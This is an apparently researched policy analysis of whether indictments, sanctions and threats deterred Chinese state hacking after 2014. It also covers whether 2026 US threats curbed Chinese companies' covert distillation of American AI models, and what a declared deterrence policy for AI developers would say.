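On 19 May 2014 the Justice Department announced charges against five officers of Unit 61398, the Chinese army hacking unit that Mandiant had exposed a year earlier. The alleged victims included Westinghouse, U.S. Steel and Alcoa. China was not going to hand over serving officers, and many in Washington doubted that the charges would achieve anything. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016) reports that Benjamin Wittes of the Brookings Institution wondered whether the charges were "a very sophisticated form of legal PR".

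The following month, at the request of the United States, Canadian police arrested Su Bin, a Chinese citizen who worked for a small aerospace firm. Su had told military hackers which files to take on the C-17 transport plane and the F-35 fighter. *Persistent Enforcement* (Hinck and Maurer, 2020) notes that the arrest got less publicity than the charges against the five officers, but that Chinese officials reportedly took it more seriously. It cites John Carlin, who ran the Justice Department's national security division at the time and later wrote that the case had a large impact on Chinese thinking. Carlin had reason to see his own prosecutions as a success, but the claim is plausible because the officers lost only the freedom to travel, while Su was taken into custody and later pleaded guilty.

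In April 2015 President Obama signed the order that allows the Treasury to sanction hackers, and by late August the press reported that his administration was preparing to use it against Chinese companies and individuals. A week before Xi Jinping's state visit in September, Obama said publicly that the measures would put "significant strains" on relations if the two countries did not resolve the dispute. Just before Xi travelled, China arrested some of the hackers on a list supplied by the US government, according to The Cipher Brief's *Cyber Indictments*. On 25 September the two presidents pledged that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking for commercial advantage. A government that did not ask what its contractors were doing could easily claim that it had not "knowingly" supported theft.

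The United States did not impose the sanctions it had been preparing. If the threat of them produced the pledge, it worked without being carried out. The approaching summit probably helped, because Xi would otherwise have had to accept sanctions on Chinese companies in the same month as a state visit.

### A 90 per cent fall

The main evidence that Chinese hacking declined comes from *Redline Drawn* (2016), by FireEye, the security company that had bought Mandiant. FireEye reviewed the activity since early 2013 of 72 groups it suspected of operating in China or supporting Chinese state interests. It found 262 compromises, meaning successful remote entries into a victim's network. Of these, 182 were in the United States and 80 were in 25 other countries. The data came from FireEye's investigations of break-ins and its monitoring of customers' networks.

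FireEye charted the number of active compromises each month, which peaked at just over 70 in September 2013, according to MIT Technology Review. *U.S. Attribution of China’s Cyber-Theft Aids Xi’s Centralization and Anti-Corruption Efforts* (Goldsmith, 2016) puts the number at 60 to 70 a month in 2014 and fewer than ten from the autumn of 2015. FireEye described a 90 per cent fall in two years, according to a Reuters report carried by Fortune, *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016).

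These monthly figures count the same compromise again in every month that the intruder was active. FireEye found 262 compromises over about 40 months, an average of only six or seven a month, so the chart could not otherwise reach 60 or 70. The figures could therefore have fallen because hackers broke in less often or because companies removed them sooner. FireEye also counted only successful break-ins, so better defences would have lowered the figures even if the hackers had tried just as hard. American companies had good reason to improve their defences after the exposures of 2013.

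The director of the National Security Agency also testified in April 2016 that hacking from China had fallen, and the head of the CIA said that intelligence agencies were uncovering fewer Chinese attacks. But both men served the administration that had negotiated the pledge, and may have wanted to show that it was working. FireEye's layoffs are more persuasive evidence. In August 2016 the company announced that it would lay off about a tenth of its staff, and executives blamed the downturn in Chinese activity. A company that sells protection against hackers has little reason to make up a decline in hacking.

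Chinese groups did not stop. Between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye saw 13 of them break into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. In April and May 2016, three groups broke into four firms that make semiconductors or the chemicals used to produce them. FireEye did not see them take any data, but one of the groups had targeted the workstation of an important researcher at a chip company in 2012. Chip suppliers were still targets after the pledge, when Chinese hacking appeared to be at its lowest.

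### Penalties, purges or better hiding

Most of the decline came before the pledge. MIT Technology Review read the chart as showing only about ten active compromises by the start of September 2015. This suggests that the pledge was not the main cause, but it doesn't rule out the penalties. FireEye dates the beginning of the decline to mid-2014, just after the charges and Su's arrest. The sharpest drop came in the summer of 2015, while American officials were preparing sanctions. FireEye thought China might have arranged that drop to avoid bad publicity during Xi's visit, but the number of compromises stayed low afterwards. Kevin Mandia, who founded Mandiant and was by then running FireEye, credited Mandiant's 2013 report, the charges and the threat of sanctions.

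Xi also had his own reasons to restrain army hackers. He had been trying to stop officers from using state resources for private gain since shortly after he took power in 2012, and some of the hacking may have been done for that purpose. The 2014 indictment alleged that a state-owned company had hired Unit 61398 to build a secret database of corporate intelligence. James Lewis, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told MIT Technology Review that China was keeping the agreement only because Xi wanted to modernise the army and reduce corruption.

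The timing of the decline fits the anti-corruption campaign better than it fits the army's reorganisation. Xi created the Strategic Support Force, a new branch of the military that took in the army's hackers, on 31 December 2015, after most of the decline had happened. Officers may have become more cautious as the reform approached, but nobody has shown that they did.

Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who had doubted the value of the pledge, proposed that the American and Chinese causes worked together. China's leaders may not have known everything their army's hackers were doing, or may have chosen to ignore it. By exposing the hackers, the United States gave Xi information he could use to bring them under control. Goldsmith describes this as closer to cooperation than coercion, because the punishments the United States had imposed or threatened were not large.

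If Goldsmith is right, the episode is a poor guide to whether exposure would deter hacking of AI developers. This kind of exposure restrains hackers only if their government wants them to stop. An army unit that steals an AI model to sell to a favoured company might get into trouble with Beijing once the United States identifies it, but if China's leaders ordered the theft, they would learn nothing new from an American indictment.

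Some hackers may have become harder to detect. Greg Austin of the EastWest Institute thought that Chinese hackers had moved from collecting huge amounts of data to choosing their targets more carefully, which would attract less attention. But in 2015 and 2016 security companies saw Chinese groups step up their spying on Russia, Japan and South Korea, among others. A researcher at Kaspersky reported that one group, called Mirage, appeared to have stopped attacking the American energy sector and turned to governments and diplomats in Russia and other former Soviet republics. Better hiding should have made the groups less visible in those countries too, so at least some of them had probably switched targets.

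FireEye did not publish separate trends for American and foreign victims. A fall in only the American figures would have been a sign that the hackers were responding to American pressure. FireEye also found no coordinated change among the groups, which makes a general order from Beijing to stop less likely. One group attacked chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States with the same tools and infrastructure from mid-2014 to June 2016.

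Hacking began to fall just after the charges and dropped fastest under the threat of sanctions, so American pressure probably accounts for part of the decline, though no one knows how much.

### The pledge breaks down

In late 2017 and early 2018, researchers in the United States began to report that Chinese hacking for trade secrets was increasing again. Some thought the Ministry of State Security had taken over from the army, according to Hinck and Maurer. The ministry often used contractors and recruited hackers, which made its role easier to deny.

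In November 2017 American prosecutors charged three people at one of these contractors, Boyusec, with stealing trade secrets from Siemens, Moody's Analytics and Trimble. Press reports and security researchers had linked Boyusec to the ministry, but the indictment did not accuse the Chinese government of anything. The company disbanded a month later. The charges may have ended Boyusec, but its hackers could still work elsewhere and the ministry could hire other contractors.

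The United States did not formally accuse China of breaking the pledge until December 2018, when prosecutors charged two men linked to the ministry over a hacking campaign known as Cloudhopper. Earlier American cases had involved theft without hacking, or hacking that ended before September 2015. The Cloudhopper hackers had broken into firms that manage other companies' computer systems, which could give them access to hundreds of businesses. Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, and Kirstjen Nielsen, the secretary of homeland security, said China had violated the agreement, and 12 allied governments issued statements condemning its behaviour.

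The indictment covers hacking from 2006 to 2018, so this group apparently kept working throughout the supposed lull. FireEye may have mainly seen the army withdraw while hackers working for the ministry continued.

After China broke its pledge, the United States did not impose the penalty it had threatened in 2015. The Justice Department reportedly wanted to sanction several Chinese firms over Cloudhopper, but the Treasury thought this would escalate the trade war too far. The Trump administration had already imposed tariffs, citing economic espionage as one reason, but it had many other complaints about Chinese trade. China therefore had little reason to expect that restraining its hackers would get the tariffs removed. In 2025, officials shelved sanctions over Salt Typhoon out of a similar concern about escalation.

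Lohn remembers the optimism of 2015 and told the congressional commission in 2026 that he now hears less of it.

### Counting attacks and sanctions

A single episode with so many possible causes cannot show how well penalties work in general, so researchers have tried to learn more by collecting many cases.

The most recent dataset contains no clear sign that penalties have reduced hacking. *Cyber Activity Balance 2025* (Bendiek, Hemmelskamp and Rottinger, 2026) uses the European Repository of Cyber Incidents, which tracks politically significant operations and governments' responses to them. Recorded operations against EU member states fell by 15 per cent, from 211 in 2024 to 179 in 2025, but the number of European targets affected rose from 357 to 388. The average number of targets per operation rose from 1.7 to 2.2, partly because attackers increasingly went after suppliers and digital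 service providers. Operations outside the EU fell by slightly more, 18 per cent, so the fall within the EU gives no reason to credit European sanctions.

Evidence about sanctions comes mostly from people who have worked on them. In September 2025 RUSI, a British defence research institute, brought together current and former officials from Britain, the United States and the EU with researchers and private security experts. They reported quite different effects on different countries:

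- **Russia:** Intelligence officers have sometimes won praise at home for appearing on a sanctions list.
- **Iran:** Hackers have had more trouble obtaining Western technology and financial services.
- **North Korea:** Hackers still steal cryptocurrency, but sanctions and seizures have made it much harder to turn into usable money.
- **China:** Sanctions on individuals have had little direct effect, though the threat of wider economic measures had some influence on the 2015 negotiations.

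These are informed opinions, some from people assessing policies they had helped to run, and RUSI did not test them against data on attacks. Another RUSI paper, *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World* (Hurel and Mott, 2025), combined a rapid literature review with consultations with eight experts. It concluded that it was unclear whether deterrence attempts had meaningfully reduced the number, scale or severity of attacks on critical infrastructure.

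The largest statistical study, Yoo and Lee's *An Unexpected Link between Export Sanctions and Cyberespionage*, suggests that export sanctions can make spying worse. It examined 747,716 observations from 2001 to 2020, each covering one country's behaviour towards another in one year. Countries under export sanctions were more likely to conduct cyber-espionage against the countries that had imposed them. The study's statistical method is meant to deal with the possibility that the spying had led to the sanctions. Yoo and Lee argue that a country that can no longer buy advanced technology may steal it.

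The sample is less informative than its size suggests. It contains about 37,000 pairings a year, but only about 77 suspected state operations became public in 2019. A government that imposes export sanctions may also be more inclined to blame the countries it has sanctioned, which would exaggerate the link. Still, the result points to a problem with using the Entity List to punish theft, because a Chinese AI company that can no longer buy American technology has more reason to steal it.

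### Charges and exposure

Studies of criminal charges mostly cover who the United States charged and why, with less on what the hackers did next. Machtiger (2022) classified every publicly released indictment of state hackers by the hackers' status, aims and targets and by the crimes charged. Hinck and Maurer had earlier collected 24 sets of charges against 93 people since 2014. Seven sets were against Chinese hackers, seven against Iranians, six against Russians, three against Syrians and one against a North Korean. Eight of the 24 concerned the theft of trade secrets or other intellectual property. Only 6 per cent of the people charged had been arrested, and none of them was a high-ranking official.

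Hinck and Maurer concluded from case studies of the five countries that charges did not appear to harm governments enough to make them stop. Contractors might be easier to influence than officers, because they can choose their clients and may want to travel or do business abroad. One of the criminals who helped Russian intelligence officers hack Yahoo lived in Canada, which arrested him and sent him to the United States. It was still unclear whether such arrests discouraged other hackers from working for governments.

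The number of cases depends on what counts as state-backed hacking. The Internet Governance Project's *Are Indictments in Absentia an Effective Deterrent for Cyber Attacks* (2019) combined Hinck's data with another list and found 39 indictments for hacking since 2014. It classed only 14 as directed at state-backed hackers, compared with the 24 sets of charges in Hinck and Maurer's collection. Much of the difference is probably because Hinck and Maurer included online influence operations and cases in which prosecutors had not explicitly blamed a government.

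Hackers who are exposed but not charged seem to change their methods more often than they change their targets. The British defence company BAE Systems studied what espionage groups did after governments or researchers exposed them. Dark Reading's *Disclosure Does Little to Dissuade Cyber Spies* reports that a few early groups went quiet, but most replaced their infrastructure and continued. An Iranian group disappeared after a report in late 2014, and a new one with similar targets emerged about a year later, possibly with some of the same people. APT10, the Chinese group behind Cloudhopper, kept operating after researchers exposed it in 2017, but it separated its campaigns from each other, which made them harder to trace.

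*The Impact of Information Disclosures on APT Operations* (2020), a study by graduate students at Columbia SIPA, likewise concluded that exposure harms most hackers too little to change their decisions, and may make them more sophisticated. The security company CrowdStrike saw no sign that indicted state hackers were becoming less active, according to OODA Loop's *New report questions effectiveness of cyber indictments*.

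Carlin might not disagree. In 2019 he said that criminal action alone "was never the strategy" and called for more sanctions on foreign companies that benefit from stolen secrets (FCW, *DOJ official says 'name and shame' is one piece of the puzzle*, 2019). In 2015 the charges came with a summit and a threat of sanctions. In most later cases, hackers faced charges, and at most some of them also faced sanctions.

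### Deterred attacks leave no trace

All these studies begin with attacks that happened, so they leave out any that a threat prevented. Suppose foreign hackers plan 100 thefts, but fear of prosecution deters them from 60. They carry out the other 40, prosecutors bring charges over ten of those, and the hackers responsible for all ten continue. A researcher who studies the ten indictments will find that none of them worked, and would find the same if the threat had prevented no thefts.

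Sanctions pose a similar problem, because a government that gets what it wants by threatening them doesn't need to impose them. *Fighting Cyber Attacks with Sanctions* covers only sanctions that governments imposed, so it leaves out the 2015 threat, the most promising case on record.

Other biases make penalties look more effective than they are. Governments tend to act when hacking is unusually bad, and it often subsides afterward whatever they do. The United States brought its charges in 2014, when FireEye's figures were close to their peak, so comparing the years before and after would probably have shown some improvement even without the charges.

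Public records also overrepresent some kinds of attack. SWP (2024), a German research institute, notes that governments publicly attribute sabotage more often than other operations, perhaps because the damage is visible. A database could record most acts of sabotage and miss most thefts. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Do States Publicly Attribute Cyber Intrusions* adds that a government that repeatedly names the same opponents distorts public understanding of who is hacking whom.

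Records of both failed and successful hacking attempts, broken down by the victim's country, could help researchers check whether hackers avoided the countries that punished them. Intercepted messages or testimony from former hackers might show whether anyone had called off an operation for fear of punishment. Most such evidence is secret, if it exists at all.

### Which hackers have responded?

The best evidence of restraint is a decline in theft for commercial advantage by Chinese army units between 2014 and about 2017. This happened under a combination of conditions that may not recur. The hackers were serving companies' interests as well as the state's, Xi Jinping was already trying to control them, and the United States threatened economic harm just before a summit that both leaders wanted to succeed. Even then, hackers working for another part of the Chinese state kept stealing.

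Businesses have more to lose from sanctions than intelligence officers do. RUSI's participants thought that cryptocurrency exchanges, technology suppliers and other companies that help hackers were more vulnerable because they need banks and foreign customers. The Chinese companies accused of covert distillation in 2026 may be vulnerable for the same reason. Contractors that work only for the Chinese state depend less on banks and foreign customers.

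North Korea's hackers have more trouble spending what they steal, but this is closer to denial than to deterrence by punishment. Making stolen assets harder to spend would not work well against the theft of an AI model, because the thief can use the model without selling it or passing it through a bank.

Russian military intelligence has shown no such restraint. When international agencies investigated Russia's doping programme and the poisoning of the former spy Sergei Skripal, its officers hacked the investigators to discredit them. Hinck and Maurer read this as a sign that public shaming had put Russia under pressure and that Russia responded with more hacking.

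The United States has hardly tried to deter ordinary espionage by punishing it. When hackers, probably working for Chinese intelligence, stole the records of 21.5 million people from the Office of Personnel Management, the US government treated the theft as traditional spying and brought no charges. Sabotage has seldom led to charges either. Only two of the 24 sets of charges that Hinck and Maurer collected concerned attacks on critical infrastructure, and in one of those, a ransomware case, prosecutors did not accuse a state.

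The theft of a frontier model could be either commercial theft or espionage. If a Chinese company or a moonlighting officer stole it to build a commercial product, the theft would resemble the hacking that declined after 2014. If the Ministry of State Security stole it to find flaws in American software, the closest precedent would be the theft of the personnel records, for which nobody faced charges. In 2016, FireEye could not tell whether Chinese groups were stealing navigation technology for the army or for industry without seeing how they used the data.

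## Did the American threats of 2026 stop the copying of AI models?

In 2026 the US government threatened several times to punish Chinese AI companies for covertly distilling American models. By early December it did not appear to have punished any of them for this. The copying continued after the first warnings. It later slowed, apparently mainly because American developers added technical safeguards.

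This dispute is the closest thing so far to a test of whether threats can protect AI developers, but it differs from state hacking, partly because the accused are companies. According to Uren's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026), Anthropic told American lawmakers in June that Alibaba, one of the accused, has shares listed in New York and business in the United States. Alibaba therefore has much more to lose from sanctions than an intelligence service. If a believable threat failed against Alibaba, it would probably fail against the Ministry of State Security too, but success against Alibaba would be weak evidence that threats work on the ministry.

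Distillation also needs no break-in, because the copier gets access as a customer, usually through accounts that middlemen have opened under false names. A provider can notice distillation more easily than a quiet theft of weights.

The law on copying models is less clear than the law on hacking. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, notes that American copyright requires a human author, so a model's answers have no copyright and "intellectual property theft" is a doubtful description. He thinks trade-secret law fits better, and that a company using fake identities to keep its access may be committing computer fraud or wire fraud. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) also favours penalties but is more cautious about the law. It advises against starting with PAIPA, the trade-secrets law that Washington later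 used against Linwei Ding's startup, because no court has settled whether answers collected on a large scale count as a trade secret.

### From accusations to an explicit threat

On 23 February Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, each consisting of a request and the model's answer. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and led Anthropic to particular researchers at DeepSeek. Defense One (2026) reports that OpenAI told a congressional committee in the same month that DeepSeek was still trying to distil its models.

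The White House responded on 23 April with a memorandum, NSTM-4. In it, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused entities "principally based in China" of distilling American models on an industrial scale. He named no company. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), the government promised to share information with American developers, help them coordinate, and develop best practices for defence. Its only promise about punishment was to "explore a range of measures". The next day the State Department reportedly sent Beijing a formal message and told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

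Congress was considering a more specific threat. On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, according to *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (O'Brien, 2026). The bill would give the executive branch 180 days to identify the companies that had run such campaigns and the suppliers of the fraudulent accounts, and would require it to publish a list of them. Officials would then vote on whether to add each one to the Entity List. The president could also choose to freeze a company's American assets.

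Just Security defends that discretion because it lets Washington offer to withhold a penalty if a company stops copying. But it also lets the president do nothing, so an accused company would have to judge from past behaviour whether the president was likely to act. In April the bill still needed to pass the full House and the Senate.

In June, Reuters reported that US officials had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List in 2025 (*US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms*, The Straits Times, 2026). American officials had accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and trying to get restricted chips. The Commerce Department never published the listings, reportedly to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, and had added nobody to the list since October 2025. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, quoted experts who welcomed the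 news as "a positive signal" for relations (*US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek*, 2026).

The threats became explicit in July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* reports that the model was good enough to set off a fall in American technology shares. On 21 July Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, threatened to sanction Chinese developers that had built their models on theft. The next day Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable generally available model, and of using advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. TechCentral reports that Bessent then said "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation.

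China's commerce ministry responded on 27 July by accusing the United States of "AI hegemonism" and threatening "all necessary measures" against any action that substantially harmed Chinese interests.

### Penalties for other conduct

On 8 September the NSA, CISA and the FBI named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu's name outside China). According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies said the six had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Saying the government knew about the campaigns is a much weaker charge than saying it ordered them. The agencies recommended ways for American companies to defend themselves, but the six companies faced no penalty beyond being named.

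The ministry replied the next day. According to the translation in the National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026), a spokesperson said that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold talks between their governments about AI. The spokesperson added that China was willing to take part, but would take countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies. The prospect of talks probably gave Washington another reason not to impose sanctions, because sanctions could have prevented the talks.

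In November the United States took two steps that hurt some of the accused companies, but neither was a penalty for copying. The first, a Commerce Department rule on overseas computing, took effect on 19 November. Chinese companies that cannot import the best Nvidia chips had been renting them in other countries. Data centres outside the United States now need a licence to provide a Chinese company with more computing power than roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. VOA reports that some operators already providing these services have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission.

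On 23 November the department put Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, on the Entity List. The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* reports that it also listed Megaspeed, a cloud company under investigation for possibly diverting chips to China, and five related companies. These were the first additions since October 2025. The department cited a "significant risk" of chip smuggling, according to Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links*.

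Alibaba says Apex has never diverted restricted chips and has promised to fight the listing by every legal means. In October a federal judge blocked certain Pentagon restrictions on the company, according to Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*. A penalty for distillation would probably face a similar challenge, and the government might then have to defend its evidence.

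As of early December, the United States does not appear to have sanctioned or listed any of the accused companies for distillation. In October it sanctioned Ding's startup and the venture firm it accused of funding him, but a jury had already convicted Ding of stealing files, and there was no such verdict against Moonshot or Alibaba.

Zhipu's case suggests that putting companies on the Entity List would not have stopped the copying by itself. Zhipu had been on the list since January 2025 for its military work, and Anthropic still caught it distilling Claude in June 2026. Zhipu got in through fraudulent accounts, which it would have needed even without the listing because Anthropic already refused to sell Claude in China.

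### Copying after the April memorandum

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, has the best figures on what the companies did next. It accuses seven Chinese companies and gives totals for five. The table also includes the figure for Alibaba that Anthropic gave lawmakers in June, which overlaps with the September figure. The daily averages are calculated from the totals.

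| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |
| Alibaba (June figure) | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 640,000 |
| Alibaba (September figure) | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |

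Nearly all of this happened after the April memorandum. The two Alibaba figures also suggest that the company's copying sped up. If the June count was complete, at most 28.8 million of the 151 million exchanges took place before 6 June. That leaves at least 122 million for the remaining eight weeks, or about 2.2 million a day, more than three times the earlier rate.

The totals do not establish that the memorandum made things worse. Anthropic strengthened its detection during the year, so it may have noticed copying it would have missed before, and after June it may have traced more of the spring traffic to Alibaba. It also chose the periods, some of which may have been unusually busy. The totals also include more than training data. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed some of their own customers' questions to Claude and returned its answers as their own, though the companies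 may also have trained on those exchanges.

Anthropic, which does the counting, urged Washington in its June letter to penalise the Chinese developers, so it has a reason to publicise large numbers. Other errors lower the count. Anthropic reports that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and a provider cannot easily recognise such conversations as distillation while they are happening.

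The April memorandum did not stop the copying, even if Anthropic's count is greatly exaggerated. If Anthropic had wrongly blamed Alibaba for nine tenths of the 151 million exchanges, the remaining 15 million would still nearly equal the February total for all three companies.

There was also little reason to expect the threats to stop the copying. Uren was unimpressed by the government's proposals in April, and in July he ridiculed it for promising to explore measures rather than take them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company puts the chance of detection at 0.9, the chance of correct attribution at 0.9 and the chance that the US government will follow through at 0.05. The chance of punishment is then about 0.04, so the penalty would have to be about 25 times the gain to deter the company. Companies that read in June about the unpublished listings had reason to think the chance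 of follow-through was very small.

Bessent's threat in July was more specific, but Anthropic's totals stop at the end of that month, so they don't show whether the copying fell afterwards. The best later evidence is about Moonshot, the company he and Kratsios had in mind. According to The Business Times, a person familiar with the company told Reuters in late November that Moonshot had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models, and that it had become harder to get training data from Anthropic's and OpenAI's. If this is right, Moonshot was still distilling American models four months after the threat, and it changed targets because of the safeguards. But this is one anonymous account, and Reuters did not report whether Moonshot was breaking Google's or Meta's terms.

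### Safeguards and delays

Reuters also reported delays at two of the companies. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but had not done so, partly because safeguards against distillation were becoming more effective, according to a person familiar with the matter. The person said the computing rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. The safeguards had also slowed Moonshot down, according to Reuters' source. Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power.

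The computing rule had been in force for only a week when the report appeared, so it probably explains little of the delay up to then. People at the two companies may be blaming American obstacles for their own engineering problems. But they also admitted that their companies had relied on distillation, which Moonshot publicly denies, and they had little obvious reason to make that up.

Anthropic describes a clearer case of safeguards changing a company's choice of target. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of Fable, which protects those abilities more strongly than Anthropic's other public models do. After the safeguards spoiled its results, Zhipu gave up on Fable. Its employees switched to an older Claude model and another American developer's leading model because they judged that both had weaker safeguards.

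This is deterrence by denial, but it protected Fable more than American AI as a whole. Moonshot's reported move to Google and Meta fits the same pattern, as does Alibaba's quick shift to a second group of accounts after Anthropic banned the first group of nearly 5,000. As long as one leading developer has weaker safeguards than the others, copiers can go there.

The middlemen make the practice harder to stop by either method. Uren describes a grey market that sells access to American models in China at 70 to 90 per cent below the official price. Its customers include academics, programmers and hobbyists, and some sellers record customers' conversations and sell them to AI developers. This market would exist even without distillation. Uren thought direct action against named companies was a more promising deterrent than Washington's other proposals, but he expected concern about trade with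 China to prevent it.

The more the companies gain from copying, the stronger a threat must be to deter them. The three American agencies wrote that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop. Fedasiuk disagrees. He attributes the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 model mainly to a change in how the company trained it, and expects that ending covert distillation would slow Chinese progress but not stop it. The reported delays fit his view better, because safeguards were only part of what delayed GLM-5.5, and on 23 November Z.ai released another model, GLM-5.4, built on one it already had.

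Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told VOA that safeguards and computing limits affect different stages of development. Other models' answers are most useful in post-training, when a developer refines a model for particular tasks, so losing them will soon delay intermediate releases. Limits on rented chips will matter more for flagship models, which first need a long and expensive pretraining run.

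The threats that the American government never carried out did less than the safeguards that American developers put into use. This does not show that threats don't work, because nobody knows what Moonshot would have done if the Treasury had sanctioned it in August, or what Alibaba would have done after seeing that happen.

The April memorandum and the September advisory also both encouraged American companies to improve their defences, so the government may have helped to slow the copying through this advice rather than the penalties it mentioned. It is hard to tell how much. In April developers were still reluctant to exchange information about distillation because they were unsure what competition law allowed, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Just Security.

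### The Chinese case

Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance. It told a Chinese newspaper in July that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. Both explanations could be partly true, because a company can design a new architecture and then train the model on answers from another company's model.

The public evidence for Kratsios's specific accusation is weak. He said Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3, but Anthropic's September report mostly describes Moonshot taking answers from Opus, another line of Claude models. The only company it describes as targeting Fable is Zhipu. The accusation may still be correct, because Anthropic published a selection of cases and the government says it has its own information. In July, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from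 OpenAI's, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*. Fedasiuk supports sanctions but wants an independent American body to verify such accusations first, because the evidence has so far come from the companies making them.

The commerce ministry mainly argues that Washington is punishing a normal practice. In its September statement, it called distillation a neutral method that developers everywhere use and said the practice helps poorer countries benefit from AI. The White House partly agrees. Kratsios has praised "legitimate" distillation and objects only to large-scale covert copying.

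The ministry also accuses the United States of double standards. It says American companies' own reports show them extensively distilling Chinese models, though its statement names none of them. In July it added that nearly 200 American startups had urged their government not to ban Chinese open models, according to Curierul Național's *China respinge posibilele sancțiuni americane împotriva companiilor de IA*. American companies do use these models. O'Brien reports that the maker of Cursor, a popular American programming tool, acknowledged basing a product on a Moonshot model.

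That comparison is weaker than the ministry suggests. Moonshot published its model for others to build on, whereas Anthropic bars Chinese companies from Claude, and the companies it accuses used false identities to get around the ban. The charge of hypocrisy is stronger on training data, because Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had used pirated books. Fedasiuk replies that Anthropic had to answer for this in an American court, while no court can make Moonshot pay. This is a fair point about remedies, but it does not answer the complaint that American developers also took other people's work without permission.

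The ministry also objects to the ban itself. It calls the geographical restrictions in American companies' terms unfair and says security agencies are using state power to enforce them for private firms. More broadly, it claims that the campaign against distillation is a pretext for preserving an American monopoly on computing power.

The November computing rule gives Chinese companies some reason to believe this. It applies to companies with headquarters in China whether or not they have copied anything, so a developer that gave up distillation would lose the same access to chips as one that continued. A restriction that applies either way cannot deter a company from copying. It may even make copying more attractive, because a developer with fewer chips has more use for answers produced on someone else's chips. Anthropic argues the opposite, that export controls limit distillation because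 distilling on a large scale itself requires advanced chips.

Washington had reasons for the rule unrelated to distillation. But a company deciding in December whether to stop copying would have seen that companies that continued were not penalized and that those that did not copy got no relief. Just Security had proposed in March that each penalty come with clear conditions for lifting it, such as a verifiable commitment to end the campaigns and dismantle the fraudulent accounts.

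## What would a clear deterrence commitment say, and why do its supporters want one?

The explicit threats that the United States made to AI companies in 2026 concerned distillation. As of early December, the US government does not appear to have said publicly how it would respond if a foreign state stole a leading model's weights, sabotaged a training run or blackmailed a developer's staff. Supporters of a deterrence commitment want Washington to decide on its response before such an attack happens. Among other things, they want a declaratory policy, which is a public statement of how a government will respond to a given act.

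### What governments have already declared

The broadest American threat is in the White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), published on 6 March. The administration promises to sanction foreign hacking companies, pursue hackers and spies, and dismantle their networks, and it warns that it will not confine its responses to cyberspace. It separately promises to "secure the data, infrastructure, and models that underpin U.S. leadership in AI", and it lists data centres among the infrastructure to protect. A foreign intelligence service could infer that the general threat covers AI developers, especially because the administration calls intellectual property theft one of the greatest threats to global economies. But the administration does not say anywhere in the strategy what it would do about an attack on an AI company.

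To show that it means what it says, the administration cites the seizure of $15 billion from online scammers, its support for an attack on Iran's nuclear sites and the capture of Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Only the scammers were punished for something they did online, and they were criminals rather than a state. The examples are evidence of what American forces can do, but a state considering stealing an AI model will want to know whether Washington punishes states for hacking.

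The threat also has precedents. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy* (2026) notes that each part of the strategy resembles earlier policy, and that the last four administrations all answered cyberattacks with sanctions and indictments. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had promised an action plan, but it did not seem to have appeared by 11 March. Later that month he said that the strategy was meant to change how adversaries calculate the risk of attacking American infrastructure, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *U.S. Cyber Strategy Aims to Reset Adversaries’ Risk Calculus Amid Iran Threats* (2026).

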